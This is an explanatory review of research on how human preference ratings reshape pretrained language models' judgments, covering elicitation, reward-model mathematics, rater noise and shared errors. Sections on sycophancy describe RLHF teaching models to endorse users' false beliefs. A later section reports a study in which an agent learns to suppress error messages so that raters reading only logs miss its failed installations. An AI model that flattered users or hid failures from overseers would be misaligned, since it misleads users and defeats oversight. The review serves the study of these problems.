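# Whether human raters correct or corrupt the value judgments of pretrained language models

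## What a pretrained model already judges, and how human ratings change it

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text. Developers train it in two phases. In pretraining, they adjust the network's weights so that it better predicts each next word in a very large body of text. The result is called a base model, or pretrained model. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. It usually uses judgments of particular answers by raters, who may be paid annotators, experts or ordinary users.

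Human ratings can fill a gap in what a pretrained model learned from its training text. They can also replace a good judgment with the raters' own errors, or with their preference for answers that agree with them and sound confident. Telling which has happened requires knowing how the model would have judged without the ratings.

### Judgments in a model trained only on text

Pretraining text is full of verdicts, in advice columns, court reports, product reviews and forum arguments. A model can better predict the word after "leaving her at the station without a phone was" if it tracks which conduct writers condemn. Writers also correct false claims and thank people whose answers worked, so the text contains similar evidence about what is true and helpful. When researchers speak of a base model's judgment, they mean its measurable tendency to give one verdict more probability than its opposite.

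The most direct way to read a judgment is from those probabilities. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, use unfinished sentences such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". They add up the probabilities of 14 positive next words ("justified", "acceptable") and subtract those of 14 negative ones ("wrong", "bad"). Then they compare the scores for two versions of a phrase. If, to use invented numbers, "Comforting a crying child" scored 0.35 and "Mocking a crying child" scored −0.25, the gap of 0.60 would be the strength of the model's preference for comforting. For yes-or-no questions, researchers at Anthropic use a similar truth score, the log-probability of a positive answer word minus that of a negative one.

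A second method, few-shot prompting, puts several sample questions with answers into the prompt before the question of interest, without changing the model's weights. Fine-tuning instead trains the model further on labelled examples and then tests it on new ones, so it can add knowledge as well as reveal it.

Researchers have also looked for moral judgments in models' internal representations. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) reported that BERT, an early language model from Google, had a "moral direction" that separated dos from don'ts. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for five kinds of moral concern (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) in seven base models. They found a separate direction for each concern in every model, though by a lenient criterion that accepted separations only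 a little better than chance. Post-training altered these existing directions, strengthening the care direction in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and weakening all five in Qwen2.5-7B, from Alibaba. Liga and colleagues found similar continuity in the attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The way the heads divide the work of producing a moral answer correlated at 0.87 to 0.97 between each base model and its post-trained version. These findings mean that human ratings act on moral judgments the base model already makes, but they don't show that those judgments are correct.

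### From a rater's comparison to a changed model

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with example answers and trains the model to imitate those answers by raising their probability. No one compares different answers to a prompt at this stage.

Next come preference comparisons. A rater reads a prompt $x$ and two answers, and picks one. The record holds the prompt, the chosen answer $y^+$ and the rejected answer $y^-$. From many such records the developer trains a reward model, a network that gives any answer a score $r(x,y)$. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the standard recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each choice as a noisy sign of an underlying strength:

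$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, raters are expected to choose each one half the time. If one scores a point higher, they are expected to choose it 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

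Suppose seven of ten raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. The best-fitting scores then put the wrong answer ahead by ln(7/3), about 0.85 points, just as they would if the seven had been right, because the data include only the raters' choices and not their reasons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that people make these judgments under instructions, in a culture and under time pressure, and that a labeller may reward a wrong answer for its confidence.

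In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from the end of SFT, and the second term is a penalty that grows as the two drift apart. The size of $\beta$ decides how far the ratings can pull the model. Most of the answers that shape the final model are ones no rater ever saw, because the reward model extends the raters' choices to them.

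Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains on the comparisons themselves, by minimizing

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)$$

The chosen answer's probability, relative to the frozen copy, must grow faster than the rejected answer's. With either method, a moral or factual judgment affects the weights only as part of a whole answer, along with its tone, length and layout.

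### Correction and corruption

Feedback corrects a judgment that was wrong before and is right after. It corrupts a judgment that was right before and is wrong after. Take 100 invented questions on which some standard fixes the right answer:

| | Right after feedback | Wrong after feedback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before feedback | 48 (kept) | 12 (corrupted) | 60 |
| Wrong before feedback | 22 (corrected) | 18 (unrepaired) | 40 |
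| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Accuracy rises from 60% to 70% because the 22 corrections outnumber the 12 corruptions by ten. Those 12 corruptions are one in five of the judgments the model originally had right. Finding them requires comparing answers question by question, because the two totals would be the same if feedback had corrected ten answers and corrupted none, or had corrected 40 and corrupted 30.

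It also matters which questions the 12 new mistakes fall on. If they are scattered, users meet an occasional new mistake, but if all 12 are on questions where the user has voiced an opinion, the model has acquired sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Some flips are noise, because a model that is close to undecided may change its answer when someone rewords the question. The count therefore needs a control, such as the number of answers that flip between two wordings with no feedback in between.

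### Elicitation and teaching

The "before" row of the table is hard to fill in because a base model continues text, and the line after a bare question could be an answer, another question or the rest of an exam paper. A wrong or random answer may mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that the prompt failed to bring it out. Researchers call the second problem one of elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it already has rather than teaching it something new.

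A base model can judge much better than its direct answers suggest. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) found in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that base models often did no better than guessing when asked directly about arithmetic solutions, common misconceptions and the helpfulness of answers, even with a carefully tuned prompt. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) report in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored barely above chance when asked moral questions directly. All four of their base models reached at least 81% with Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which uses no human labels and instead has the model generate its own mutually consistent ones.

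The clearest demonstration is in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, in which Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues put sample questions into the prompt and labelled them true or false at random. These prompts closed 53–93% of the accuracy gap between bare questions and prompts full of correctly labelled examples. Random labels cannot show the model which answers are right, so the improvement must come from making the task and its format clear. On a further task, guessing the sex of a blog's author, random labels lowered accuracy. A stray space at the end of the prompt also lowered scores, because the Llama models tend to continue such a space with a number.

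Human labels can teach a pretrained model things that elicitation can't draw out of it. Wen and colleagues invented a rater who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and their method did no better than chance at predicting that rater's choices, because nothing in what the model had learned about good poems pointed to this preference. The number of labels also matters. When Shrivastava and colleagues raised the number of correct labels from about 2,000 to about 30,000, fine-tuning on them gained some ten further percentage points, while the methods without labels mostly gained nothing. They take this as a sign that larger training runs teach the model something new.

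High elicited scores need some caution too. Wen and colleagues had no access to Llama's pretraining text, so they could not check whether it contained the benchmark questions. The tests were also favorable to elicitation. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) examines prompts in which another feature competes with the truth, such as whether a statement agrees with a character in the prompt. An elicitation method can pick out that feature instead.

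The choice of prompt can change the comparison in the table. Suppose the base model gets 60 of the 100 questions right when given the bare question, but 75 with a better prompt. The assistant still gets 70, so its apparent gain of ten over the base model becomes a loss of five.

### Better by what standard

Many value judgments can't be checked against facts, unlike a solution to an arithmetic problem or the claim that Los Angeles gets less rain than Boston, which are either right or wrong.

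Logical consistency is a less demanding standard. A model that rates answer A above answer B should not also rate B above A. This test requires no outside authority, but it is weak because a model that reversed all its comparisons would also pass.

Researchers usually fall back on measuring how closely a model's judgments agree with those of a population. The Commonsense Norm Bank, one of the collections that Alizadeh and colleagues used, holds about 1.7 million crowd judgments, and its creators present it as a description of what the participants thought, without claiming that they were right. Opinion polls serve the same purpose on political questions. The score depends on which population is chosen, because the same training run can move a model closer to American annotators and further from Indian ones.

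Other standards try to capture careful judgment. ETHICS, a benchmark of moral scenarios, discarded ambiguous items and kept those on which, for example, four of five annotators agreed. This makes its labels more reliable but removes the disputes on which raters' influence might matter most. In the helpfulness data of Wen and colleagues, the gold label (the answer a benchmark treats as correct) is the majority of four human votes, while each training item has one vote, so the two labels differ mainly in how carefully they were made. Experts could also set the standard. Yu and colleagues cite work by Dillion and colleagues in which people rated a model's moral advice at least as highly as a professional ethicist's, although those ratings measure how the advice came across to readers.

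Alizadeh and colleagues judged models against a written charter instead of a panel of human raters. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities and counted how often a model denied that a group had a right. Base models denied the right in about 12% of statements, and their post-trained versions did so in about 10%. Denials fell sharply when the statement said that a group *should* have the right. Some of the apparent prejudice may therefore have come from reading "have" as a factual claim, since many people lack these rights in practice. A change in score can't be counted as a moral correction without knowing whether the model was judging which rights people have or which they should have.

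### When a change is the raters' doing

Post-training mixes human ratings with written examples and material from other AI systems, so even a clean difference between a model's judgments before and after post-training does not show that raters caused it. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the source of preference labels as an "oracle", which may be a person or a scoring model.

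In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how models' stances changed during each training stage. They put 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion to successive checkpoints and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Most of the change came during SFT, before any training on comparisons. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and GPT-3.5, raised the neutral share of its answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, and that share neared its peak within the first tenth of training. The neutrality probably came from GPT-3.5. Preference training on two popular datasets then changed stances much less. The researchers attribute this to the chosen and rejected answers in the data, which differed more in style and length than in opinion. They describe the effect as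 minimal to none, though training with one method related to DPO still raised the share of answers supporting climate action by 27 points.

Google's Gemini models show a comparable pattern. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compares versions that had only pretraining and SFT with the production models, and finds them remarkably similar on safety measures. It does not extend the claim to other model families. Traits are also hard to trace within the SFT data. Google DeepMind's companion post, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, reports that removing examples with an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly.

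AI labels may indirectly pass on human ratings. When Wen and colleagues trained a Llama model to judge helpfulness, it reached 65.2% accuracy with labels from GPT-4o and 65.5% with labels from people. They suggest that the human data used to train GPT-4o may limit accuracy.

We can attribute a change to raters with some confidence if the comparison starts from the SFT model, so that the effects of imitation aren't mistaken for those of feedback, and if both models get prompts that suit them. The labels should also come from people and lean in the same direction as the change. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) checked the last condition directly in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They described 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user, and used a regression to find which features predicted the human choice. They then optimized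 answers against a reward model trained partly on human choices to see which behaviours became more common.

Stronger evidence comes from changing the labels and holding everything else fixed. Bhatia and colleagues did this with artificial labels. For 9,453 prompts, they generated one answer in favour of a position and one against, labelled the favourable answers as preferred in one run, and reversed the labels in another. Any difference between the runs must therefore come from the labels. With DPO, support on immigration rose by 53 points in the run that preferred favourable answers. With the standard form of RLHF, it barely moved in either run, probably because the penalty kept the model close to its SFT copy. A lack of change after RLHF is therefore poor evidence that the ratings were harmless, since a weaker penalty might have let them change the model. Wen and colleagues made a similar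 comparison with real ratings, training two assistants in the same pipeline, one with a reward model built on human labels and one without.

The standard must also be independent of the raters being evaluated. If the same kind of annotators supply both the training labels and the gold labels, a mistake they share will appear in the table as a correction.

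## Theory: when rater error shifts a model's judgments, and when a rating adds information

A model trained on raters' choices averages out their mistakes when these tend in different directions, but learns them as if they were true preferences when they tend in the same direction.

### Random error and systematic error

Take two answers, one better than the other, and suppose that raters would choose the better one 80% of the time if every click recorded what they thought. Now suppose that 20% of the clicks are slips, equally likely whichever answer the rater meant to choose. The better answer wins 0.8 × 0.8 of the comparisons through accurate clicks and another 0.2 × 0.2 through slips that happen to reverse a mistaken choice, which makes 68% in all. For a true preference $p$ and a flip rate $\varepsilon$, the recorded preference is

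$$\tfrac12 + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

Random flips pull a preference towards 50%, but they reverse it only if they affect more than half of the labels. If the better answer would win 80% of comparisons without errors, flipping 20% of the labels at random lowers that to 68%. In the Bradley–Terry model, its lead in score shrinks from ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, to ln(0.68/0.32), about 0.75. The reward model still learns the right preference, but more weakly, and the developer needs nearly four times as many labels to establish it with the same confidence.

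A developer who knows the flip rate can undo its average effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the correction for DPO, where $\mathcal{L}(a,b)$ is the usual loss when a rater prefers $a$ to $b$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y^+,y^-) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y^-,y^+)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The same arithmetic converts the 68% back to 80%, since (0.68 − 0.20)/0.60 = 0.80. At a flip rate of one half, the denominator is zero and the labels carry no information. The guide puts most real flip rates between 5% and 20%.

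Finding out which particular labels are wrong is harder. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each comparison a reliability weight: 1 for a trusted label, ½ for an uninformative one and 0 for a reversed one. They prove a limit on any such method. If a flip is as likely as not, even someone who knows the true score gap $d$ between two answers will misjudge whether a rater's single label was flipped with probability at least $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. That is 20% for a gap of 1.39 and just under 5% for a gap of 3, but 50% for a tie, so errors on close calls stay in the data.

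Their method also has to start from an ordinary DPO fit that already points in the right direction, because reversing every label and every weight together would explain the choices equally well. The comparisons alone therefore can't be used to detect that most raters are mistaken.

A systematic error can reverse a preference that random flips at the same rate would not. Suppose that 40% of raters always choose the more confident answer, here the wrong one, while the others choose as before. The right answer now wins 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, of comparisons, so the preference has reversed. If 40% of the labels had flipped at random instead, the right answer would still have won 56%. Collecting more labels helps the reward model learn the right preference despite random flips, but with a systematic error like this one, it makes the model more likely to learn the reversed preference.

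Some errors fall between these cases. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the chance that a label is flipped depend on the length of the answers, since raters find it harder to stay attentive through long ones, and on how clearly the model separates the two answers. As long as fewer than half the labels on each pair are flipped, no preference is reversed, but the model learns preferences between long answers more weakly than those between short ones.

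The raters' circumstances could also produce either kind of error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider people who rate answers under stress. If their moods vary independently around a stable judgment, averaging removes most of the effect. If distressing work shifts many of them the same way for a long period, averaging does not remove the shift, even when each person works alone. They present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, but have not measured such a shift.

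### From raters' choices to the model's behaviour

Sharma and colleagues found a systematic bias in real preference data towards answers that match the user's beliefs. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how training on data with this kind of bias changes a model. They count an answer as sycophantic if it endorses a false belief conveyed in the user's prompt.

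They idealize the RLHF objective by letting training set the probability of every answer directly. They also write the penalty weight as $1/\beta$, so here a larger $\beta$ means stronger optimization. If $\pi_0$ is the model before preference training, usually the SFT model, the best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi_\beta(y|x) = \frac{\pi_0(y|x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{\beta r(x,y)}\right]$$

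Each answer's old probability is multiplied by a weight that grows with its score, then divided by $Z$ so the results add up to one. No other policy does better, because the objective equals $\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\ln Z - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)\right]$, and the subtracted term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\beta$.

Now let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false claim and 0 if it corrects the claim. After training, the average of $g$ is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g\,e^{\beta r}]/Z$. Subtracting its average before training gives

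$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when, among the answers the model already gives, the agreeing ones tend to carry larger weights. If $p$ is the share of agreeing answers before training, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers, the change equals

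$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

Suppose that every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correcting answer, and that $\beta$ is 1. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by $e$, or about 2.72. A model that agreed with the false claim 20% of the time now agrees about 40% of the time, but one that agreed 1% of the time now agrees only about 2.7% of the time. The table extends the calculation to larger products of optimization strength and reward advantage, since increasing either has the same effect.

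| Agreement before training | After, with β × advantage = 1 | After, with 3 | After, with 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 17% | 60% |
| 20% | 40% | 83% | 97% |
| 50% | 73% | 95% | 99% |

Shapira and colleagues conclude that a confident model is largely protected, because the factor $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero. The first column is consistent with this, but the protection weakens as optimization gets stronger. In the last column, a model that almost always corrected the claim now usually endorses it. The protection also depends on how confident the model is when the user has voiced an opinion. A model may reject a myth 99% of the time when asked neutrally but only 80% of the time when the user says they believe it.

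The same factor limits correction. If a model repeats a misconception 99% of the time and the reward favours the truth by one point, weak optimization lowers that rate only to about 97%. Ratings have the most effect on questions where the model was undecided.

When optimization is weak, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1+\beta r$, and the change is approximately

$$\beta\, p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the mean reward gap, the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones. The sign of this gap then decides whether sycophancy rises or falls. Under stronger optimization the highest-scoring answers dominate the average weights, and the direction can change. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case, here with invented numbers. Every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of correcting answers score 0 and the other 5% score 5. The correcting answers average only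 0.25, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 agreement rises from 20% to 21%. With $\beta$ at 1 it falls to about 7.5%, because training now favours the few excellent corrections. A few very appealing flattering answers could just as easily reverse a reward that favoured correction on average.

The reward gap comes from mixed pairs, in which raters compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one. Comparisons within either group can't shift the scores of one group against the other. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the labels are unlimited, the score difference for each pair equals the log-odds of the raters' choice, so

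$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

where the average runs over mixed pairs of an agreeing answer $y_1$ and a correcting answer $y_0$. Raters who choose the agreeing answer in 73% of comparisons on every such pair produce a gap of one point, the advantage used in the example.

Because the formula averages log-odds, a strong preference counts for more than a mild one. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time on nine pairs in ten, but only 1% of the time on the tenth, where the agreeing answer is outrageous. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, yet the mean reward gap slightly favours correction. Counting how often raters choose agreement can therefore give the wrong prediction. The formula can also fail when no set of scores reproduces the raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers in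 which the average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32 but the best-fitting scores favour correction by 0.07.

This lean follows whatever stance the user takes, so a dataset with equal numbers of users on each side of a debate can still teach a model to agree with all of them. The result does not imply that RLHF always increases sycophancy, a point the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also makes. If raters favour corrections on mixed pairs, the same equations predict that training reduces sycophancy.

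### How often public reward models favour agreement

To test whether real reward models favor supporting the user's stance or accuracy, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from the sycophancy benchmark of Sharma and colleagues. In some prompts the user tentatively suggests an answer, and in others the user disputes the model's first reply and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first. They then scored the answers with three public reward models, which have between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters and were trained on human comparisons.

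The reward models gave corrective answers the higher average score on most prompts, but agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40%. That share was similar across the three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier reply than when the user suggested an answer.

The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and returns the one with the highest reward, so a larger N means stronger optimization. The answers came from a different model than the ones that supplied the original 128. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, which supports the predicted direction of change.

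They also compared an SFT model with a version trained further by reinforcement learning, and the further-trained version was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts. This can happen even if reward models favour correction on most prompts, because the overall change also depends on the size of each gap and on how evenly split the model was.

The 30–40% figure is a rough guide to how raters affect assistants. The two instructions also changed the style of the answers, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment, so reward models may prefer an encouraging tone or less hedging whatever the content. In one of the three prompts they drew at random for closer inspection, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is no factual mistake to correct. Developers often use larger reward models and private data. The theory also assumes unlimited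 comparisons and exact optimization. The test measures the reward models' scores, not the raters' choices, so some of the lean could come from how the reward models generalized.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may find the agreeing answer kinder or more supportive without sharing the user's belief, or the rater may hold the same misconception. If shared misconceptions matter much, the bias should be greatest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because the rater then always shares the user's belief. They have not tested this conjecture. If it holds, training on ratings that users give in their own conversations would produce more sycophancy than training on ratings from independent annotators.

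They also propose a remedy, which subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the worked example $\lambda$ is 1, which cancels the agreeing answers' advantage and keeps agreement at 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that don't raise agreement above its starting level, the penalized policy stays closest to the ordinary RLHF result. The penalty prevents new corruption but leaves the original 20% of errors in place. Using it also requires detecting agreement and knowing which user claims are false. Agreement is often implicit, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this exact correction, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty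 reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

They see their result as support for replacing human feedback with explicit rules or AI oversight, but an AI judge can have the same bias. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) trained a model with AI judges whose instructions either emphasized or suppressed one of 20 values. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the emphasized version of every value produced more unwarranted agreement than the suppressed version. The instructions that most directly rewarded agreement called for validation, deference or the avoidance of conflict. The experiment used a single model and does not show how common the problem is in deployed assistants, but it does show that a biased judge, whether human or AI, is enough to produce the effect.

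### What a single rating is worth

A rater with no lean at all can still make a model worse if the model was more accurate to begin with. Suppose a model answers 80% of some yes-or-no questions correctly and a rater answers 70% correctly, and that their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 questions, the expected results are:

| | Rater right | Rater wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 56 | 24 | 80 |
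| Model wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

If the model always defers to the rater, its accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, because the rater corrects 14 answers and corrupts 24. The model is right on 24 of the 38 questions where the two disagree, or about 63%, so someone who knows only that they disagree should side with the model.

The rating is still informative. When the model and the rater agree, they are right 56 times out of 62, or about 90%, but when they disagree, the model is right only 63% of the time. A developer can therefore use a single rating to identify which of the model's answers would benefit more from further checking.

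With enough raters, a majority vote can be more accurate than the model. A majority of three independent raters, each right 70% of the time, is right about 78% of the time, still slightly below the model. A majority of five is right about 84% of the time. Combining the raters' votes with the model's answer can be more accurate than using either alone. If two independent raters both reject the model's answer, it has a 42% chance of being right. With five raters, the best rule is to keep the model's answer unless at least four of them reject it, and this rule is right about 88% of the time.

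In preference training, a reward model pools labels from many similar answers rather than deferring to one rating at a time, so independent mistakes partly cancel, as they do in a vote. Raters who are right 70% of the time can in principle train a model that is right more often than they are, if the questions have something in common that the reward model can learn.

*RLTHF* (2025) reversed the human labels that conflicted with a model's judgments, which were 25% of the labels in one dialogue dataset and 20% in a dataset of summaries. DPO produced a larger improvement with the reversed labels than with the originals.

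### Shared mistakes

Asking more raters helps only if they make different mistakes. Five raters who all believe the same myths are no more accurate than one. The advantage can disappear even when raters share only some mistakes. Suppose that 20 of the 100 questions involve a misconception that every rater holds, and that raters answer the other 80 correctly 87.5% of the time. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of five now reaches only about 79%. No number of raters can take it past 80%, the model's accuracy without them.

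The effect of deferring to this majority depends on which questions the model gets wrong. If the model is wrong on the same 20 questions, because it learned the same misconception from its training text, the raters correct none of its errors and corrupt about one right answer. If the model is right on those 20 questions and wrong on 20 others, the raters correct nearly all of its errors and introduce about 21 new ones. Accuracy after deferring is about 79% in both cases.

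Smaller correlations also matter. For an average of $n$ ratings whose errors correlate at $\rho$, the effective number of independent ratings is

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If raters' errors have a correlation of 0.2, a hundred raters give about as much precision as five independent ones. Developers often check quality by measuring how well raters agree, but as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, this doesn't remove a bias that raters share. A shared bias can even make the labels look more reliable, since people who make the same mistake agree with one another.

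Shared mistakes also make agreement between model and rater less informative. If the rater is wrong on every question the model gets wrong, and on ten others, the two agree on 90 questions and are right on 70 of them, or 78%. An answer they agree on is then slightly less likely to be right than the model's answers overall, which are right 80% of the time.

### Preferences that only the rater knows

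These calculations assume that a question has an answer independent of the rater. When the question is what a particular person wants, that person's judgment largely determines the right answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that one user may value a detailed answer that another finds too long, and that caution suited to a safety-critical setting can annoy people in casual conversation. A model can learn from pretraining text that people's tastes differ without learning what this user prefers.

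The calculation then gives the opposite result, and ratings correct the model by adding information it lacks. Suppose the model guesses a user's preference correctly 60% of the time, while the user's own label, allowing for slips, is right 95% of the time. When the two disagree, the user is right about 93% of the time. The same holds for local knowledge, such as the tone an organization uses with its customers or what counts as polite in a particular town, if little of it appears in the training text.

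Pooling ratings can then do harm. If 70% of users prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones, a reward model that ignores who is asking will favour short answers for everyone. The Bradley–Terry model treats this split exactly like a group of identical raters who each choose the short answer 70% of the time, although the two groups should be served differently. Plank argues that disagreement among annotators often carries information, and Davani and colleagues found that models that keep individual annotators' views can outperform majority votes on subjective tasks (both cited by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk).

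Who should rate a reply therefore depends on what the rating is for. The person who wrote the prompt knows best whether the reply was what they wanted, but if Shapira and colleagues' conjecture is right, they are a poor judge of whether it should have contradicted them. A single preference comparison combines both judgments.

### Raters who see only part of the work

Even careful, unbiased raters can all be wrong in the same way if they see only part of what the model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this mathematically. In its setup, the model has access to the full state of its environment, while the rater sees only some observations, forms beliefs about what probably happened, and prefers whichever outcome looks better on average given those beliefs.

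In their main example, an AI agent installs software on a user's computer, and the rater reads a log of the results. The agent can suppress error messages, so if the log is empty, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped an installation or hid a failed one. Suppose a skipped installation is worth 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6 (these values are invented). A rater who thinks a skipped installation and a hidden failure are equally likely values an empty log at −3, the average of 0 and −6. The rater therefore prefers a hidden failure to a visible one, although the hidden failure is worse. The rater would prefer the visible failure only if they thought a hidden failure was more than five times as likely as a skipped installation.

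Having more raters read the same log would not help, nor would collecting more comparisons. Lang and colleagues show that even with unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF learns an outcome's apparent value when each state always produces the same observation. They prove that if the policy that looks best to raters is not actually the best, it must show at least one of two faults relative to the best policy. One is deceptive inflation, in which the model looks better than the best policy and leads raters to overestimate it more. The other is overjustification, in which the model performs worse than the best policy but leads raters to underestimate it less.

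The reason is a short piece of bookkeeping. Write $J$ for a policy's true performance, $J_{\text{obs}}$ for its apparent performance, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ for the average amounts by which raters overestimate and underestimate it. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$$

The policy that RLHF selects looks better to raters than the best policy but performs worse, so raters must overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than they do the best policy. Lang and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with a program that prints nothing when it installs correctly. If a rater is too quick to suspect that no output means failure, the agent learns to produce long logs that the user would rather not read.

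The same analysis covers DPO, which also learns from how outcomes appear to raters. The analysis can also extend to answers with no hidden actions. Lang and colleagues note that a rater who doesn't fully understand a situation may miss a falsehood, just like one who can't see it. Someone rating medical advice outside their knowledge can read the whole answer but can't tell whether it is true.

A developer could try to repair the ratings by modelling what raters believe when they see each log. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly. In four versions of the software examples, standard RLHF never found the best policy. The adjusted method found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. Some ambiguity can remain even with unlimited data and perfect knowledge of the raters' beliefs. A successful installation produces the same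 log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the raters' choices reveal only an average value for the two cases and can't show that one is worse. Developers could also pay for full inspection of some cases or let raters question the model about what it did.

The proofs assume that raters calculate expected values consistently. Lang and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic but optimistic, because they expect the problems with real people to be at least as bad. Their theorem also compares the trained model with the best possible policy, but judging whether ratings corrected or corrupted a model requires comparing it with the model before the ratings. For example, an agent that failed at most installations before training could improve a great deal under raters who read only the log, and still learn to hide its remaining failures.

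## Studies of raters and of the preference data they produce

What a model learns from raters' mistakes depends on whether the mistakes are random or systematic, and researchers have looked for both kinds in real ratings. Several studies use HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic with about 169,000 comparisons. For each comparison, a crowdworker chose between two answers from an AI assistant.

### Agreement between raters

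In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 paid participants recruited through Prolific to judge 20 pairs each from HH-RLHF. Their choices matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Wu also cites a figure from the dataset's creators, who reported that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the dataset's crowdworkers about 63% of the time.

Raters who do better than chance and make independent mistakes agree with each other less often than they are right. For example, two raters who each pick the better answer 75% of the time agree on about 63% of pairs. Wu estimates from the same 63% agreement rate that 10–15% of the labels are noise, but two raters with error rates that low would agree on 75–82% of pairs. Agreement of 63% implies an error rate closer to 25%. A perfect judge would match raters with that error rate only 75% of the time. Anthropic's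 52-billion-parameter reward model predicted about 72% of the crowdworkers' choices, which may be close to that limit.

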